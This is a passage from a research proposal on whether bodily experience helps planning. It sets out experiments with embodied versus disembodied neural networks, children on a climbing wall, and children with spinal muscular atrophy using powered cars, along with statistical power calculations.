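The researchers test recovery by breaking a tool or moving an object halfway through a task. A network that finishes 80% of undisturbed tasks and 60% of disturbed ones keeps three quarters of its performance. Finally, the networks draw up timetables for a school, again after a short practice period. The networks that had a body should also do better at timetabling if they learned planning in general from it, but should lose their advantage if they only learned about objects.

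For each task length $L$, the researchers can estimate the effects of the switches with a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P_L}{1-P_L}=\alpha+\beta_B B+\beta_C C+\beta_O O+\beta_T T+\beta_{BC}BC+\beta_{BT}BT+\dots$$

$P_L$ is the chance of success. $B$, $C$, $O$ and $T$ stand for body, control, order and text, and each equals ½ when its switch is on and −½ when it is off. If $\beta_B$ is 0.69, having a body doubles the odds of success, for instance by raising the success rate from 50% to 67%. The term $\beta_{BT}$ shows whether a body helps more or less when the network has also been trained on text about plans. Each yoked network learned from its partner's experience, so the analysis must treat the two as a pair.

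Researchers should decide before training which results would count against which claim.

| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| Networks without a body, control or staged order finish most 1,000-step tasks and choose the right tool 1,000 steps ahead | The machine claim |
| Body, control and staged order, alone and together, make less difference than a limit set in advance | The practical claim, for worlds like this one |
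| Control helps just as much without a body | The claim that useful experience has to be bodily |
| Text about plans doesn't help with long tasks | The social account, as applied to these networks |
| A body helps just as much with text about plans as without it | The idea that inherited experience can replace a body |
| A body helps with village tasks but not with timetables | The claim that bodily experience teaches planning in general |

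If all the networks failed at 1,000 steps, we would learn nothing about necessity, because they might be too small. If only the networks with everything switched on succeeded, that would strongly support the embodied account but would not prove the machine claim, because someone could later succeed with a different architecture.

With 64 networks on each side, the margin of error for the effect of a body is about ±0.35 standard deviations of the variation between networks, so the experiment could miss a small but useful effect. Interactions are harder to detect because the margin of error for a difference between two effects is twice as wide. Researchers would need four times as many networks to measure an interaction as precisely as a single effect.

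### Knowledge that nobody meant to supply

Even with the plans removed, the text could still pass human knowledge to the networks. For example, "The cook turned down the heat before the milk boiled over" doesn't mention a goal, but a reader can infer what the cook wanted and how she got it. It would be safer to have a program write the text from a record of events in the village, and to give the village invented rules that a network couldn't have learned from human writing, such as salt melting iron.

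The designers' knowledge is harder to remove from the simulator. To provide a command such as "put the pot on the fire", they have already divided the world into pots, fires and useful actions. A network with a body has to learn some of these divisions itself, so the commands might give the other networks an unfair advantage. Researchers could check by training an extra group of networks whose commands only push an object a few centimetres. If this group did much worse than the group with ready-made commands, the designers' knowledge would account for some of the latter's success.

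Yoked networks learn from actions that a partner chose, so their planning may also depend on those choices. Another group could learn from recordings of random actions instead. If that group planned as well as the yoked networks, the partner's choices would not have mattered much.

Networks trained with equal computation may still receive different amounts of information. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image takes up 12,288 bytes, while a typed command takes up about 20. But counting bytes wouldn't solve the problem, for the same reason that it didn't in LeCun's comparison between a toddler and a text corpus. Researchers could instead test how well each network predicts what will happen in the village, then compare the planning of networks that predict equally well. If the networks with a body still planned better, a more accurate world model could not be the whole explanation.

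The order of tasks is also hard to test on its own, because an active network that starts with hard tasks fails at most of them and so sees different events from one that starts with easy tasks. To test order alone, researchers can record one active network and train two passive copies on the recordings, giving one copy the original order and the other a shuffled order.

### Choosing a route and climbing it

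Musculus and colleagues have published a way to separate cognitive planning from motor planning in children. They use a climbing wall, about 2.4 by 3.6 metres, with holds that light up and sense touch. In one version of the task, each hold lights up only after the child has touched the previous one, so she has to work out how to reach it but not where to go afterwards. In another, she shows a whole route with a laser pointer or on an app without climbing it, which requires cognitive planning but very little motor planning. Climbing a route of her own choice requires both.

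Infrared cameras record the child's movements, and the researchers can also measure how long she studies the wall, where she looks and how many holds she uses. In *Theory-Driven Development of an Embodied-Planning Paradigm* (2025), Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues later used data from 212 people to check the method's reliability and validity.

Even pointing out a route depends on knowing one's own body. Musculus and colleagues cite a study of six- to eleven-year-olds in which those who judged their reach more accurately completed more routes. So a child who got better at pointing out routes after climbing lessons might have learned how far she can reach rather than how to plan.

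Where a climber looks is also hard to interpret. In *Embodied planning in climbing* (Luis-del Campo, Morenas Martín and colleagues, 2024), 18 experienced men studied a wall for up to two minutes before climbing it. They used 65% of the holds they had looked at and 4% of the others. But the count covers all 21 holds on the wall, including seven footholds that the climbers had no reason to grasp. If none of the climbers looked at the footholds, these would account for 126 of the 134 cases in which a climber had not looked at a hold.

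A training experiment, newly proposed here, would be more informative. Researchers would put children aged seven to nine in groups of three with similar reach. One child would point out routes on a climbing wall without climbing. The wall would then light up her choices one at a time for a second child, who would climb them while the first watched. The third child would choose and climb her own routes. In half the groups, an adult would also explain how to choose a route, for instance by looking for a hold with several others within reach. After eight weeks, all the children would solve tower puzzles, which don't depend on how far they can stretch.

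If both children who climbed improved more than the one who only pointed, this would support the embodied account. If both children who chose routes improved more than the one who followed the lights, making choices would seem to matter more than moving. If the groups that heard an explanation did better, that would support the social account. If nobody improved more than anyone else, this would not refute the claim about humans, because all the children had been moving around for at least seven years before the first lesson.

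### Electric cars and a planning game for children with SMA

Children who can hardly move have had much less of this experience. *AMEsobreRuedas Early Powered Mobility in Children with Spinal Muscular Atrophy Type I* (Palomo-Carrión, López-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial for children with SMA type I aged ten months to five years. One group uses adapted electric toy cars in three half-hour sessions a week for twelve weeks, then without restriction for four weeks. The other group continues as usual and gets the cars later.

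The protocol's abstract gives a sample of 24 children, but its main text gives a required sample of 26 and a recruitment target of 32 to allow for dropouts. The main outcomes are participation in everyday activities, functional ability and quality of life. None of the outcomes measures planning, and the closest to a test of thinking is a questionnaire about social and cognitive skills that parents complete.

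*Learning outcomes of infants and young children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Díaz-López, Palomo-Carrion and colleagues, 2026) reports some results. Sixteen children enrolled and nine completed the twelve weeks. The children got better at driving, mostly in the first four weeks, and made progress towards goals their families had helped to set. The paper covers only the group that got the cars immediately, so we can't tell from it how much the children would have changed without them.

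*From Survival to Participation* (Díaz-López and Palomo-Carrión, 2026), a review of the research programme, reports that improvements in social and cognitive skills were associated with better quality of life, and that learning to drive was associated with taking part in more activities at home. It reports no planning test. It cites a separate paper on the randomised comparison, but describes the evidence on powered mobility in SMA as limited.

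A future trial could add a planning task that children control with their eyes. This is a new proposal, although researchers have already used eye tracking to test children with SMA. The task could be an on-screen version of the maze described earlier, in which a wrong turn leads to a trap one or two levels down. The child would choose a direction by looking at an arrow for a second. Toddlers would get a simpler version, in which they must look at a key to open a box before they can choose the toy inside.

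Because nobody needs to use their hands, better hand control could not explain a higher score, but the extra attention that families and therapists give a child who is learning to drive might. The trial should therefore include a third group of children who spend the same amount of time with the same adults, playing a game in which they steer a character around a screen by gaze.

If the children with cars planned better than the other two groups, moving through real space would seem to contribute something that acting on a screen does not. If both active groups planned better than the waiting group, interactive experience would be enough to explain the result. If all three groups planned equally well, the trial would prove little, because with 13 children in each group the margin of error is about ±0.77 standard deviations, and even a large benefit could be missed.

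The waiting list makes it easier for parents to accept the trial, but the second group gets cars after a few months. Researchers can compare children with and without cars only during those months, and children take years to learn to plan several steps ahead.

### Children treated early and late

New drugs for SMA allow another comparison. Some children start treatment soon after birth, before they show symptoms, and many of them learn to move much better than children who start later. If early movement helps children learn to plan, those treated early should be better planners at school age.

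Published drug studies have focused on outcomes other than planning. *Transforming Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, a review of these studies, describes one in which children with type I spinal muscular atrophy were more than seven months old when they started injections of the drug nusinersen into the spinal fluid. The researchers recorded survival, help with breathing and feeding, and motor function. The proposal to compare planning in children treated early and late is new.

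Its main weakness is that the drugs may also act directly on brain cells, which need the same protein. If early-treated children planned better, the cause might be healthier brain cells rather than crawling. They may also have had fewer breathing problems and been able to speak sooner.

Siblings would make a fairer comparison than unrelated children. Parents often learn that a baby has SMA because an older child already has it, so the younger one can start treatment much earlier. The two grow up in the same home and usually have the same number of copies of SMN2, the backup gene that affects how severe the disease is. But comparing them still wouldn't separate the effect of movement from the effect of the drug on the brain.

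Without delaying any child's treatment, researchers could randomly offer some children in both the early-treated and late-treated groups a car to move around in from an early age. If lack of movement had held back the late-treated children, the cars should help them more than the early-treated children, many of whom can already get around. If the cars helped neither group and the early-treated children still planned better, a direct effect of treatment on the brain would be a more likely explanation. Better breathing or easier conversation could also produce that result, so the researchers would have to record both.

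### How many children these experiments need

Suppose researchers compare two equally large groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations. The number of children they need in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because $d$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the necessary sample size.

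| True difference | Children in each group | Total | In each group, with a good test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 350 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 13 |

According to the sample-size calculation in the Spanish protocol, 13 children per group are enough to detect a "medium effect size" of 0.5. If that means half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups that size would miss the effect about three times in four.

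These sample sizes are manageable for healthy children. The climbing experiment would need 189 children, in 63 groups of three, to detect a difference of 0.5 between any two roles. Researchers could recruit that many from a few large schools.

Researchers need a larger sample if they have to assign whole classes than if they assign children individually. Serino and Ossmy propose giving some nursery classes toys that children have to fit together or stack, while other classes continue as usual. Children in the same class share a teacher and tend to resemble each other, so each additional child provides less new information. If the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.1 and each class has 15 children, the sample must be 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 times as large. To detect a difference of 0.3, the researchers would need 420 children in each group, or 56 classes altogether.

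Even the simplest comparison would be difficult for SMA because so few children have it. Palomo-Carrión and colleagues give an incidence of about 1 in 11,000 births. At that rate, a country with 320,000 births a year, about as many as Spain, would have about 29 babies with SMA of any type each year and would take twelve years to reach 350. SMA News Today's *Current therapies aid motor function in SMA type 1 children in Spain* reports that only 60 families in the national registry had a child with type I, and 51 of them took part in a study. The children in the study ranged from three months to fifteen years old, so many would be too young or too old for the trial with cars.

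Hospitals in several countries could pool their results if they used the same planning task at the same ages. Each hospital would have to assign its own children to the two groups at random, so that differences in care between hospitals affected both groups equally. Seven countries with as many willing families as Spain would provide roughly the 350 children needed to detect a difference of 0.3. Researchers could also include children with other conditions that limit movement but usually spare the brain, such as arthrogryposis, in which babies are born with stiff joints.

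Testing children before the experiment also reduces the number needed, because their first scores predict some of the differences between their final scores. If the two scores have a correlation $r$, the required sample size is multiplied by $1-r^2$. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.7, which roughly halves the numbers. The correlation may be lower in toddlers, whose scores can depend on whether they have just napped.

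Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces this kind of noise. Suppose half the variation in scores on a single test comes from chance and half from real differences in ability. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations in ability would then require about 126 children in each group, instead of the 63 needed if chance didn't affect scores. If each child took the test four times, averaging the scores would reduce the number to 79 per group.

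Comparing each child with herself requires the fewest children. Luis-del Campo and colleagues calculated that they needed only 15 climbers to detect a difference of 0.8 between two measurements of the same person, measured in standard deviations of those differences. Researchers could give children cars at different times, since a child whose car was taken away after two months would still remember what she had learned. Suppose 20 children take the gaze test every week and get their cars in a random order over several months. The scores of those still waiting would show how much children improve through age and practice at the test, and researchers could check whether each child's planning improves faster once she starts to drive. This would work for a benefit that appears within weeks but not for one that takes years, because all 20 children would have cars long before anyone could detect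 it.
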